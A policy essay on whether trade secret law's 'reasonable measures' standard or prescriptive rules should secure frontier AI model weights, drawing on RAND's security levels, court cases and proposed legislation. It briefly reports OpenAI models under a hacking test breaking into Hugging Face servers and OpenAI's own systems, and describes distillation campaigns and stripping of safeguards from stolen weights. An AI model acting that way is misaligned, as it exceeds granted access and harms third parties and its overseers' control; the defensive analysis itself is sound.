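# Could the "reasonable measures" standard of trade secret law govern the security of frontier AI model weights?

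## Model weights, trade secrets, and the difference between a standard and a rule

Trade secret law protects valuable business information as long as it stays out of general circulation and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Courts have applied that test to recipes, customer lists, manufacturing processes and software. Frontier AI models are those at or near the most capable level of the day, and their weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, are a newer and far more expensive candidate for protection. Developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights. The public may also have a stake, because a thief could use a capable model for hacking or for work on biological weapons, and judges in trade secret cases have rarely had to consider that kind of loss. Could the courts' flexible test still govern the security of weights, or would prescriptive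 security rules protect them better?

### The value of a copied file

A model's weights are the numbers that hold everything it learned in training, and a computer can copy them like any other data. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for a study of weight security, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Running it also requires the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which an attacker might work out from the file itself.

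A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot supervise a stolen copy. Many of the restrictions on a deployed model are built into the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes how a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

No one can recall model weights once copies have spread. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that when developers publish weights on purpose, hosting sites can remove the model, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. The same would be true of stolen weights. A court can order a known thief to delete a file and pay damages, but it cannot establish that no other copy exists on a drive in another country. If the file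 circulates widely enough, the information may cease to be secret, and the owner would then probably lose trade secret protection against everyone who comes across it later.

The size of model weights makes them easier to protect. RAND points out that an engineer can leave with an architecture memorised, whereas stealing weights means moving a very large file, a transfer the company can monitor or block. Much of the older case law concerns departing employees who remembered a customer list or a process, which no monitoring could have detected.

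### Distillation and unauthorised use

A rival can obtain much of a model's value without touching the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is contested when a rival sends another company's model a great many carefully chosen questions through the ordinary customer interface and trains on the answers. According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026), Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Elon Musk conceded in court that his US company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

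Whether distillation counts as trade secret theft is unsettled. Federal law treats reverse engineering as lawful, and paying for access to a product in order to study it looks like reverse engineering. But the big developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and Tishler finds some support for the developers in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 decision of a federal appeals court. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. The court held that collection on that scale could be improper even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. No court has yet ruled on this argument for an AI model in a published decision.

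Copying a model's weights and distilling the model require different defences. Encryption and locked server rooms protect the weight file, but they do not stop a customer from distilling the model through repeated queries. Developers can defend against distillation at the customer interface with identity checks and query limits, but this is difficult too. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation campaigns spread across model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to avoid detection, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. RAND includes distillation in its catalogue of 38 ways to attack weights because it considers mimicry a kind of theft, but it lists distillation separately from methods of copying the file.

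Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a different problem from losing the weights. Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, describes a group of outsiders who reportedly gained access to a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. Such access can do serious harm while it lasts, but the developer can cut it off, whereas it cannot stop somebody who holds the weights from using the model.

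### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public between then and early December 2026.

That record is a little less clean than it sounds. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, a Meta language model in 2023, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, the file leaked through outsiders who had received it from the developer. Whether to call that theft is partly a matter of vocabulary. Trade secret law has no separate category for leaks, and a recipient who passes on a secret in breach of a duty of confidence can be liable just as a burglar can.

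In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. Software agents with authorised access can therefore misuse it, as human insiders can. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

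The absence of a confirmed theft is good evidence that stolen frontier weights are not circulating openly, but weak evidence that no intelligence service has them. RAND notes that the most persistent attackers usually go undiscovered for years, and the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

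### The legal test

The federal definition of a trade secret, in *Definitions* (2021), 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), covers business, scientific and technical information of almost any kind and in any form, on two conditions. Its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to protect its secrecy, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage.

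State law is close to the federal statute. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that at least 46 states and the District of Columbia have adopted in some form according to *What Is a Trade Secret?*, requires "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances" to maintain secrecy. Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires whoever lawfully controls the information to have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances", and the EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 repeats the phrase. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) explains that American law treats a trade secret as a form of intellectual property, while TRIPS and the European tradition treat its misuse as unfair competition. Despite this difference, the four texts require nearly the same precautions. The federal statute omits "the circumstances", but it is hard to see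 how a court could judge whether measures were reasonable without considering them.

None of the four names a security control. Sachdev (2025), in an article on cybersecurity and digital trade secrets, notes that the federal statute leaves "reasonable measures" undefined and quotes an appeals court's remark that it "gives scant guidance". Tishler writes that frontier weights "comfortably satisfy" the definition of a trade secret. That is surely right about their value and about rivals not having them, but whether the precautions were reasonable depends on what each developer did, so the claim cannot hold for weights as a class.

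Trade secret law makes reasonable precautions a condition of the owner's right to sue, not a duty owed to anyone else. If a developer left its weights on an unprotected server and a stranger copied them, the developer would lose or badly weaken its case against the stranger, but it would not have violated trade secret law. Under the statute, no agency could fine it, and a hospital later attacked with the stolen model could not sue it.

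The same condition applies in criminal law, where the public has a more direct interest. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, lists the owner's reasonable measures as part of what makes information a trade secret in a prosecution. A prosecutor who charges somebody with the completed theft of a trade secret must therefore prove that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Other offences do not require this proof. The OpenAI engineer is charged with intercepting conversations, and that charge does not depend on how well OpenAI guarded its secrets.

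### Standards and rules

"Reasonable measures" is what legal theorists call a standard, a test whose content somebody decides case by case. A prescriptive rule states in advance what people must do. Driving law contains both. "Drive at a safe speed for the conditions" is a standard, and a driver may learn what it required only when a judge reviews an accident. "Do not exceed 30 miles per hour" is a rule, so drivers know what it requires before setting off. But the rule can be too lax or too strict, since it permits 28 in thick fog and forbids 33 on an empty road at dawn. The standard can in principle give the right result in both cases, if the driver and the judge both assess the conditions well.

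A rule for model weights might require two people to approve every request to read them. A standard would require the developer to control access reasonably, and a court or regulator would decide, perhaps years later, whether one approval had been enough.

Security specialists face a similar choice. RAND observes that general frameworks, such as the widely used one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved towards letting each organisation define its own requirements, while frameworks for a narrow type of system tend to be more concrete. RAND warns that an organisation can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive one can lead it to focus on a list of requirements instead of its actual weaknesses.

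### RAND's five security levels

Any comparison needs some way to express how secure a system is. RAND grades protection by the strongest attacker that a system is likely to stop:

| Level | Attacker the system should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who run untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
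| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable nations in the handful of operations they give top priority |

SL3 is the first level that covers threats from employees. RAND describes insider threats as one of the biggest risks for a system that has reached SL2, so a company can follow ordinary good practice against outside hackers and still be exposed to its own staff. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public security commitment.

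RAND defines the levels by results and lists, for each level, the measures it estimates to be the minimum for achieving the result. A legislature could therefore enact the result as a standard ("be secure against insiders") or the list of measures as a set of rules. RAND itself describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 involve but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states.

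### What it would mean to "govern" weight security

A legislature could turn the courts' test into a new public duty, requiring frontier developers to take reasonable measures to protect their weights and allowing a regulator, or the people harmed by a theft, to enforce it. Alternatively, a government could enact nothing and rely on existing trade secret law, hoping that developers who want to keep their right to sue will guard the weights well enough for everybody else. A new duty would depend mainly on whether judges and regulators can tell good security from bad. Relying on existing law depends on that too, and also on whether developers value the ability to bring a future lawsuit enough to pay for protection that largely benefits other people.

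One approach protects weights better than another if fewer thefts succeed for the same combined burden of slower research and spending on guards and hardware. The comparison has to specify the attacker, because a measure that stops a resentful employee may barely delay a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unattainable with the technology then available, and different legal wording would not have changed that. The choice between a standard and a rule could matter more at SL2 to SL4, where known measures exist and a developer can decide whether to pay for them. Too few thefts have been confirmed to compare the number under each approach, so the evidence has to come from how courts have judged other companies' precautions and from industries where governments have already tried both.

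## The case for a flexible reasonable-measures standard

Trade secret statutes leave judges to work out what "reasonable measures" requires. Two appeals court decisions, one about a half-built chemical plant and one about spare parts for printing presses, contain much of the reasoning that a supporter of the flexible standard would want to apply to model weights. Both courts applied state law, decades before Congress gave trade secret owners a federal civil claim in 2016, but both had to consider what counts as a reasonable precaution.

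### DuPont's unfinished plant

On 19 March 1969, two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took sixteen pictures from a plane of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. A client had hired them. DuPont had developed a secret, unpatented process for making methanol. Because the plant was unfinished, parts of the process were visible from directly above, and DuPont alleged that a skilled person could deduce the process from photographs. DuPont employees noticed the plane, traced the photographers that afternoon and asked who had hired them. The Christophers refused to say, and DuPont sued them.

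In *E.I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, rejected the Christophers' argument that they had done nothing the law could punish because they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and betrayed nobody's confidence. Judge Goldberg's opinion allows a competitor to take a finished product apart or do its own research, but not to skip that work by taking a process from an owner who is making reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

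DuPont could have put a temporary roof over the site, but Goldberg thought this would "impose an enormous expense to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick". Courts might expect an owner to build "ordinary fences and roofs", he wrote, but he would not make owners guard against "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable methods of espionage now available".

The roof passage is at least as much about cost as about foreseeability, though lawyers could read the opinion as requiring owners to guard only against predictable spying. A flight over a building site was foreseeable in 1969, and Goldberg compared it to a schoolboy's trick. He excused DuPont because of the price of a roof that it would have needed only until it finished the plant.

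For model weights, the same reasoning would probably oblige a developer to watch for terabytes of data leaving its servers, because the attack is obvious and monitoring costs little compared with the value of the file. A developer would probably not lose its rights because an intelligence service had exploited a flaw in its chips that nobody else knew about. Goldberg wrote that what counts as "improper" depends on time, place and circumstances, and the same is true of what counts as a reasonable precaution. Now that anyone can buy a drone, courts might have less sympathy for a builder who leaves a secret process in the open.

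The Fifth Circuit's holding is narrower than the opinion's language suggests. The court was predicting how Texas courts would answer a question they had not faced, and it decided only that DuPont's allegations, if true, stated a valid claim. No court had yet tested what DuPont had done to protect the site.

### Rockwell's drawings

*Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) is more useful on precautions, because the court had a detailed record of them. Rockwell made newspaper presses and replacement parts. When it wanted an independent machine shop to make a part, it gave the shop a "piece part drawing" showing the materials, dimensions, tolerances and manufacturing methods. Rockwell believed nobody could work out this information from the part itself.

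Two Rockwell employees with access to these drawings later joined DEV, a competitor. Fleck became its president. Peloso joined after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant and Rockwell fired him. Rockwell sued in 1984, and pretrial disclosure turned up 600 piece part drawings at DEV, including 100 of Rockwell's. DEV said it had obtained them lawfully from Rockwell's customers or machine shops, but it could not show which customers or shops had supplied them.

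Rockwell had been careful in some ways and casual in others:

| What Rockwell did | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Kept the drawings in a vault, in a building open only to authorised employees with identification | Engineers could copy the drawings they signed out, on the understanding that they would destroy the copies |
| Had its 200 engineers sign confidentiality agreements | Machine shops could make copies too |
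| Had the machine shops sign agreements and stamped each drawing as proprietary | Shops kept drawings after finishing an order, although their agreements required them to return them |
| Considered a shop's ethical standards before hiring it | Shops that bid for a job and lost could keep the drawings as well |

Tens of thousands of copies were circulating outside the vault, many of them outside the company. The trial judge concluded that Rockwell had no trade secrets because it had not taken reasonable precautions, so he granted summary judgment for DEV, deciding the case without a trial.

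The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling. Judge Richard Posner's opinion gave two purposes for requiring precautions. The first is evidentiary. The harder an owner has made it to get a secret lawfully, the more likely it is that a rival who has it obtained it wrongfully. Spending on protection is also evidence that the secret is valuable, and Posner saw no reason for courts to bother with information that its owner had not thought worth guarding. The second purpose is remedial. If an owner has let a secret enter the public domain, a rival could have taken it from there for free, so damages would give the owner a windfall.

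Posner then treated the amount of precaution as a balance between its benefits and its burdens. More security is evidence that the secret has value and makes a leak less likely, but it costs money and slows people down. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share one drawing, "huddled over" it in the same room, and the company might have had to stop using outside machine shops. He concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". Because the balance differs from case to case and estimating it takes people who know the field, a judge should settle it without a trial "only in an extreme case". Rockwell's case was not extreme, and a reasonable jury could have found that the company had done enough, so Posner sent the case back.

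Judge Posner decided only that a jury could find Rockwell's measures reasonable, though the opinion is easy to read as deciding that they were.

Posner's method suits weights better than his reasons do. A developer faces the same kind of trade-off as Rockwell, because researchers who must work in a sealed room, or wait for a second person to approve each use of the weights, will get less done. But the evidentiary purpose matters less for weights. DEV could at least claim that it had acquired the drawings from somebody entitled to pass them on. Two companies that train models separately do not arrive at the same billions of numbers, so a rival's possession of an exact copy of unreleased weights already strongly suggests misappropriation, whatever security the owner had. The cost of training is also strong evidence of the weights' value, regardless of what the owner spent on security. A public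 duty to protect weights would have to be justified by the danger to outsiders, which neither of Posner's two purposes covers.

### From drawings to weights

Goldberg and Posner were writing about industrial competition, but their reasoning still supports a good argument for imposing their test on AI developers as a public duty.

The first argument for a flexible standard is that its demands vary with the circumstances. Under Posner's balancing, a more valuable secret justifies more expensive protection. Sachdev cites Milgrim's treatise on trade secrets for the view that a company's size, character, location and staff may affect what is reasonable. A developer with a model that could help people build biological weapons would have to do far more than a start-up with a customer-service chatbot, and no legislator would need to define the two categories. Weights that once needed armed guards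 may also need much less protection after rivals publish better models, and under a standard the developer can reduce its security without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

Posner also argues for leaving the design of security measures to people who know the system. A company that trains on its own servers and one that rents computing power from a cloud provider have different weak points, and a single list of controls may suit neither. This argument is stronger because RAND's experts disagree about the top level of its scale. A legislature that wrote detailed rules for that level today would have to take a side in their dispute.

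Joel Bush, a lawyer at Kilpatrick Townsend, argues in *Gen AI* (2025) that courts have applied trade secret law to one new method of spying after another for more than fifty years without new legislation. The Supreme Court relied on the DuPont decision in 1974. The Eleventh Circuit drew on it in 2020 in *Compulife*, which involved a bot that harvested millions of insurance quotes, and when the dispute returned in 2024 the court again compared the bot to the plane in the DuPont case. Another court refused to dismiss a claim that Princeton University had used purpose-built software to collect files whose location a design website had hidden. Bush expects generative AI to be the next such technology, and suggests that a model's saved versions, known as checkpoints, can qualify as trade secrets.

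This is decent evidence that the law can hold new kinds of thief liable, but much weaker evidence that it makes owners improve their defences, which is what matters for weight security. In Bush's new-technology cases, flexibility favoured the owner: DuPont did not have to build a roof, and Compulife did not have to foresee the bot. He quotes the Eleventh Circuit's remark that even "no measures to protect" a secret might be reasonable against some kinds of reconnaissance. That may be fair between two competitors, because the thief should not profit from a clever new method. But a ruling that the theft was hard to anticipate does not help someone whom a third party attacks with stolen weights.

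Courts sometimes find an owner's precautions inadequate. Bush discusses *Nationwide v. Mortensen*, a 2010 decision in which an insurer kept information in a password-protected database but left the same information unprotected in paper files. The insurer lost its claim because an outsider could read the paper files. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that encrypts its main copy of the weights but leaves a copy on a test server unencrypted. Bush says that reasonable measures must "evolve" as secrets become easier to discover, and the Goldberg and Posner opinions give courts the means to require that. But passwords and unlocked files were already familiar in 2010, and none of the cases in Bush's article shows a court demanding more of owners because attackers had improved.

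### Kaplow's economics of rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow, is the best-known economic treatment of the choice between rules and standards. Kaplow distinguished the two only by whether officials work out what the law requires before people act or afterwards, not by how simple the law is. A table of speed limits for fog, rain and clear nights would be complicated, but it would still be a rule because drivers could read it in advance. This weakens one common argument for standards, that rules are bound to be crude, because lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they are willing to spend the time and money to make it.

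Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards at three stages: making the law, learning what it requires, and applying it. A rule costs more to make, because lawmakers must investigate the problem in full. A standard costs more at the other two stages, because each company has to predict what a court will decide and each court has to investigate for itself. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on how often the situation arises. If thousands of dry cleaners throw away the same chemical every week, a government should test it once and publish a rule, but writing a rule for a rare compound that one laboratory uses once would be wasteful.

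A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let R and S be the costs of making the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of each later decision under them. The rule is cheaper overall when the number of decisions, n, is large enough:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, with invented figures, that detailed rules for weight security cost $10 million to develop and a standard costs $1 million, and that each security decision costs a developer and its regulator $20,000 under the rules and $200,000 under the standard, mostly for advice and argument. The rules would save money only after 50 decisions ($9 million divided by $180,000), which ten developers making two decisions a year would reach in two and a half years. If new hardware or attack methods made the rules obsolete after one year, the regulator would have spent an extra $9 million to save $3.6 million, and would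 have to write new rules.

So a field with few companies and fast change looks like a good candidate for a standard. Frontier developers also avoid one of the main drawbacks Kaplow identified in standards. People who find legal advice expensive, such as small business owners, may act on a bad guess about what a standard requires. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford lawyers and security engineers.

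The number of companies does not show how many security decisions they make. Developers rarely choose a new data centre design, but they constantly decide who may read the weights, and the sensible answer may not change much from year to year. By Kaplow's reasoning, these access decisions could justify a rule even if the rest of weight security did not.

The other problem is that a standard is cheap partly because officials rarely have to apply it. With few developers and few known thefts, courts would issue few rulings, and without rulings nobody would learn what the standard requires. Any ruling would probably come after a theft that no court could reverse. Kaplow's framework can account for this because it compares the harm people cause under each kind of law as well as the legal costs. But the calculation above includes only the costs of drafting and advice, so it omits the harm from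 theft, which is larger than either.

### Flexible wording in AI law

The European Union has already enacted a security standard for advanced models. Article 55 of its AI Act (2024) requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, clarifies that this includes protection against theft and accidental leaks of the model, and mentions securing weights through access controls and other measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances".

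The Act combines this standard with a rule about who must follow it. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, so a company can usually tell in advance whether it is covered, but not exactly what "adequate" will mean. Until official technical standards exist, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

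Article 55 is the closest existing law to a public-law version of "reasonable measures". A developer cannot avoid it by choosing not to sue thieves. It also shows that legislators can use open-ended wording for so technical a subject, though only enforcement decisions will reveal whether that wording improves security.

American law has no federal equivalent for weights. The Federal Trade Commission has long required reasonable security for consumer data, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. In September 2026, a broader federal duty looked possible for a few weeks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported for Reuters that senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing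 catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of unsafe models, companies could challenge that in court, and states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. This would have solved one problem with the trade secret test, since an official could have examined a company's precautions before anything went wrong. However, Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and the reports do not mention the theft of weights, so it is unclear whether a developer that designed a model carefully but stored it carelessly would have been in breach.

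The senators had not published the bill's text by then, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). President Trump said existing powers were adequate, and by the end of the month the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, as saying there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could consider a bill only after the November election. No senator appears to have introduced the senators' bill by early December.

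Other members of Congress have since put forward more detailed proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. These bills are mainly about testing models, so they are little evidence of how Congress would write a security duty, but they suggest that some legislators want an agency to settle the details in advance.

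Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has a stated purpose of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries", according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, but its methods are less relevant to securing model weights. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities, decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and design a voluntary framework for their developers. Under that framework, developers could let the government examine a covered model for 30 days before deployment. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the president had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns about American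 competitiveness. The order expressly disclaims any power to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Supporters of flexibility can cite the order as evidence that the administration preferred cooperation to detailed mandates, but it is not an example of a reasonable-measures standard. Such a standard is binding even though it is vague about what people must do, whereas a company that ignored a voluntary framework would have broken no law. By December, it was doubtful whether the framework was still voluntary. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and write that the licensing regime in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

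### Fair notice

A company that must take "reasonable" measures cannot look up which precautions to buy. It may spend too little and discover its mistake in court, or spend too much because its lawyers are nervous. Defenders of the standard usually answer that precedent fills this gap as judges decide cases, but in trade secret law that happens more slowly than one might expect, partly because of the *Rockwell* decision. If judges may settle only extreme cases, they will write opinions mostly about owners who did almost nothing or almost everything. Disputes between these extremes go to juries, which do not normally explain which precaution was missing.

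Sachdev tries to provide the missing guidance without turning the standard into a rule. Writing in the intellectual property journal *IDEA*, he accepts that "reasonable" is even less clear for digital secrets than for paper ones, because the methods of attack and defence keep changing. He proposes a framework that companies could use to plan their cybersecurity, and that judges could use to assess it or to instruct a jury. The framework begins with three factors: the value of the secret, where and how the owner stores it, and who or what may want access to it. The specific security measures that follow take up about half of the article.

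The three factors fit model weights well. The weights are enormously valuable, they may be stored across several data centres, and foreign governments are among those who want access to them. A developer that worked through the factors would start, as RAND does, with the attacker it has to stop. Sachdev developed the framework for marketing secrets such as customer lists and pricing plans, although he expects much of it to apply to any digital secret. That origin matters most for the third factor, because few intelligence services would mount a major operation to steal marketing secrets.

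The framework would also help with a difficulty in Posner's reasoning. He wanted people who know the field to estimate costs and benefits, but he left the decision to a jury. Sachdev quotes a 2023 guide for judges in trade secret cases, which warns against expecting jurors to know what security risks a business faces or how it could reduce them. Expert witnesses can explain this, and a shared set of questions would help opposing experts address the same issues. A regulator enforcing a public duty could employ its own specialists and publish the framework in advance as guidance.

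No court has to follow Sachdev's framework, and following it would not guarantee that a court found a developer's measures reasonable. The developer would know that it had to consider theft by a foreign state, but not whether a jury would regard a successful theft by that state as proof of poor security or as one of the "unpreventable" methods that Goldberg did not require companies to guard against.

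## The case for prescriptive security rules

A developer that had to follow a list of required controls could look up where it may keep its weights, how many people may copy them and who has to test its defences. It would not need to guess how a jury might view a theft by a foreign intelligence service. An inspector could check its compliance before anyone tried to steal the weights.

### One file, one gap

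Weights are easier to write rules for than most trade secrets. Rockwell had tens of thousands of drawings in circulation because its engineers and machine shops needed them to make parts. A developer's weights sit in a few very large files, and the developer can locate every authorised copy. Posner left the details to each case because companies' circumstances differ, but frontier developers are all protecting the same kind of file.

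Posner's balancing is also weak when a thief needs only one gap. A jury could give Rockwell credit for its vault and forgive the copies outside it. RAND warns that spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another. If a company has a second, less secure copy of its weights, a thief can take that one, however good the rest of its security is. A jury might find a developer with nine out of ten sensible controls reasonable, but a rule that required all ten would make the developer add the missing one.

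Judge Goldberg would not make owners guard against spying they could not prevent. That was fair to DuPont, but the most capable spies are among the thieves the public has most reason to fear. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes a standard operation by a leading state as the work of up to about 100 experienced people over a year, with a budget of up to $10 million. The top nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. A developer deciding for itself how much to spend on security would weigh that threat against its own possible losses, which do not include the harm a stolen model does to others. RAND similarly argues that flexible frameworks, which let each organisation define its own security, are reasonable when mainly the organisation's own finances are at stake but a problem when its failures affect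 society.

A developer also cannot rely on fixing its security after a first failure, because nobody can recall copied weights. Rockwell, by contrast, could have tightened its rules after losing some drawings and still protected the rest.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and the agencies would publish the levels within six months. The existing rules are a good model for how to structure the new ones, but the timetable looks optimistic because the agencies would first have to agree on how to measure a model's danger.

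### The main controls

The most detailed source for a list of rules is RAND's 2024 study. Six of its controls do much of the work:

| Control | What it mainly stops | Where it appears on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Theft of a forgotten or poorly guarded copy | Servers only at SL2, a few centrally managed locations at SL3, physically separate storage at SL4 |
| Few people with access | Copying by one insider, or by a hacker using an insider's account | Relevant staff only at SL2, numerical limits at SL3 |
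| Hardened interfaces | Copying by people who are allowed to use the weights | SL3, with specialised hardware at SL4 |
| Insider-threat programme | Resentful, bribed or planted employees | SL3, with closer monitoring at SL4 |
| Confidential computing | Reading the weights from a server's memory while the model runs | SL4 |
| Outside testing | Weaknesses that the company's own staff have missed | Basic review at SL2, expert attack teams from SL3 |

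At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a system that limits how much data comes out. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve copying the complete file. The experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A legislature that wrote "20" into law would be choosing a sensible compromise, since no study has shown where the safe limit lies.

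Hardened interfaces are practical because most people who use the weights do not need to read them. A researcher can send data to the model and receive the results without opening the file. But RAND notes that many existing tools give their users full access, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Those tools would break the rule, and researchers who could not do without them would have to work in a sealed room with no network connection, like the engineers Posner imagined huddled over a single drawing. He thought that burden too great for protecting printing press parts, but it may be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

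An insider-threat programme at SL3 includes background checks for all employees, new screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and training in reporting suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Better reporting might therefore have caught some of them earlier, though the figure does not count innocent employees who behaved the same way. At SL4, a company would monitor people with direct access as strictly as the US military monitors staff who handle nuclear weapons.

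Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing covers this gap by having the chip decrypt the weights inside a protected area, using a key that never leaves that area. Only approved code runs there, and it can output only the model's answers. A hacker who took over the server would find only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not resist physical attacks. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked it as the fourth most important task in AI security. If a law had required it in 2024, companies would have had to use something they could not reliably buy, and RAND sensibly listed it with the words "when available".

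Other requirements leave almost no room for judgment. RAND gives companies two weeks to install routine software updates on staff devices at SL1, seven days for security updates at SL2 and two days for critical ones at SL3. An inspector could check compliance from a log, so no jury would have to decide whether nine days was reasonable.

The list rests on expert judgement. Nobody has compared thefts at companies with and without these controls. Rules based on SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed, would therefore have firmer support than rules for higher levels.

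### A cap on outbound data

A limit on how fast data can leave the place where a company stores its weights is a good example of a rule an inspector can check. A thief would need about 22 hours to copy out one terabyte at 100 megabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

RAND suggests a much tighter cap for SL4, limiting the data that leaves in a year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. The company would enforce the cap in hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief could make do with a compressed or partial copy, and so to set the cap as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size.

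| Cap on outbound data | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Time if a tenth of that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 5 per cent of the file a year (about 13 kilobits a second) | 20 years | 2 years |

A cap mostly gives a company more time to notice a theft. With the fastest connection in the table, a thief could start on Saturday morning and finish before anyone came to work on Monday. With the 1-megabit cap, a company that reviewed its traffic every week would have about 13 chances to notice the theft of the full file, but perhaps only one if the thief needed just a tenth of it.

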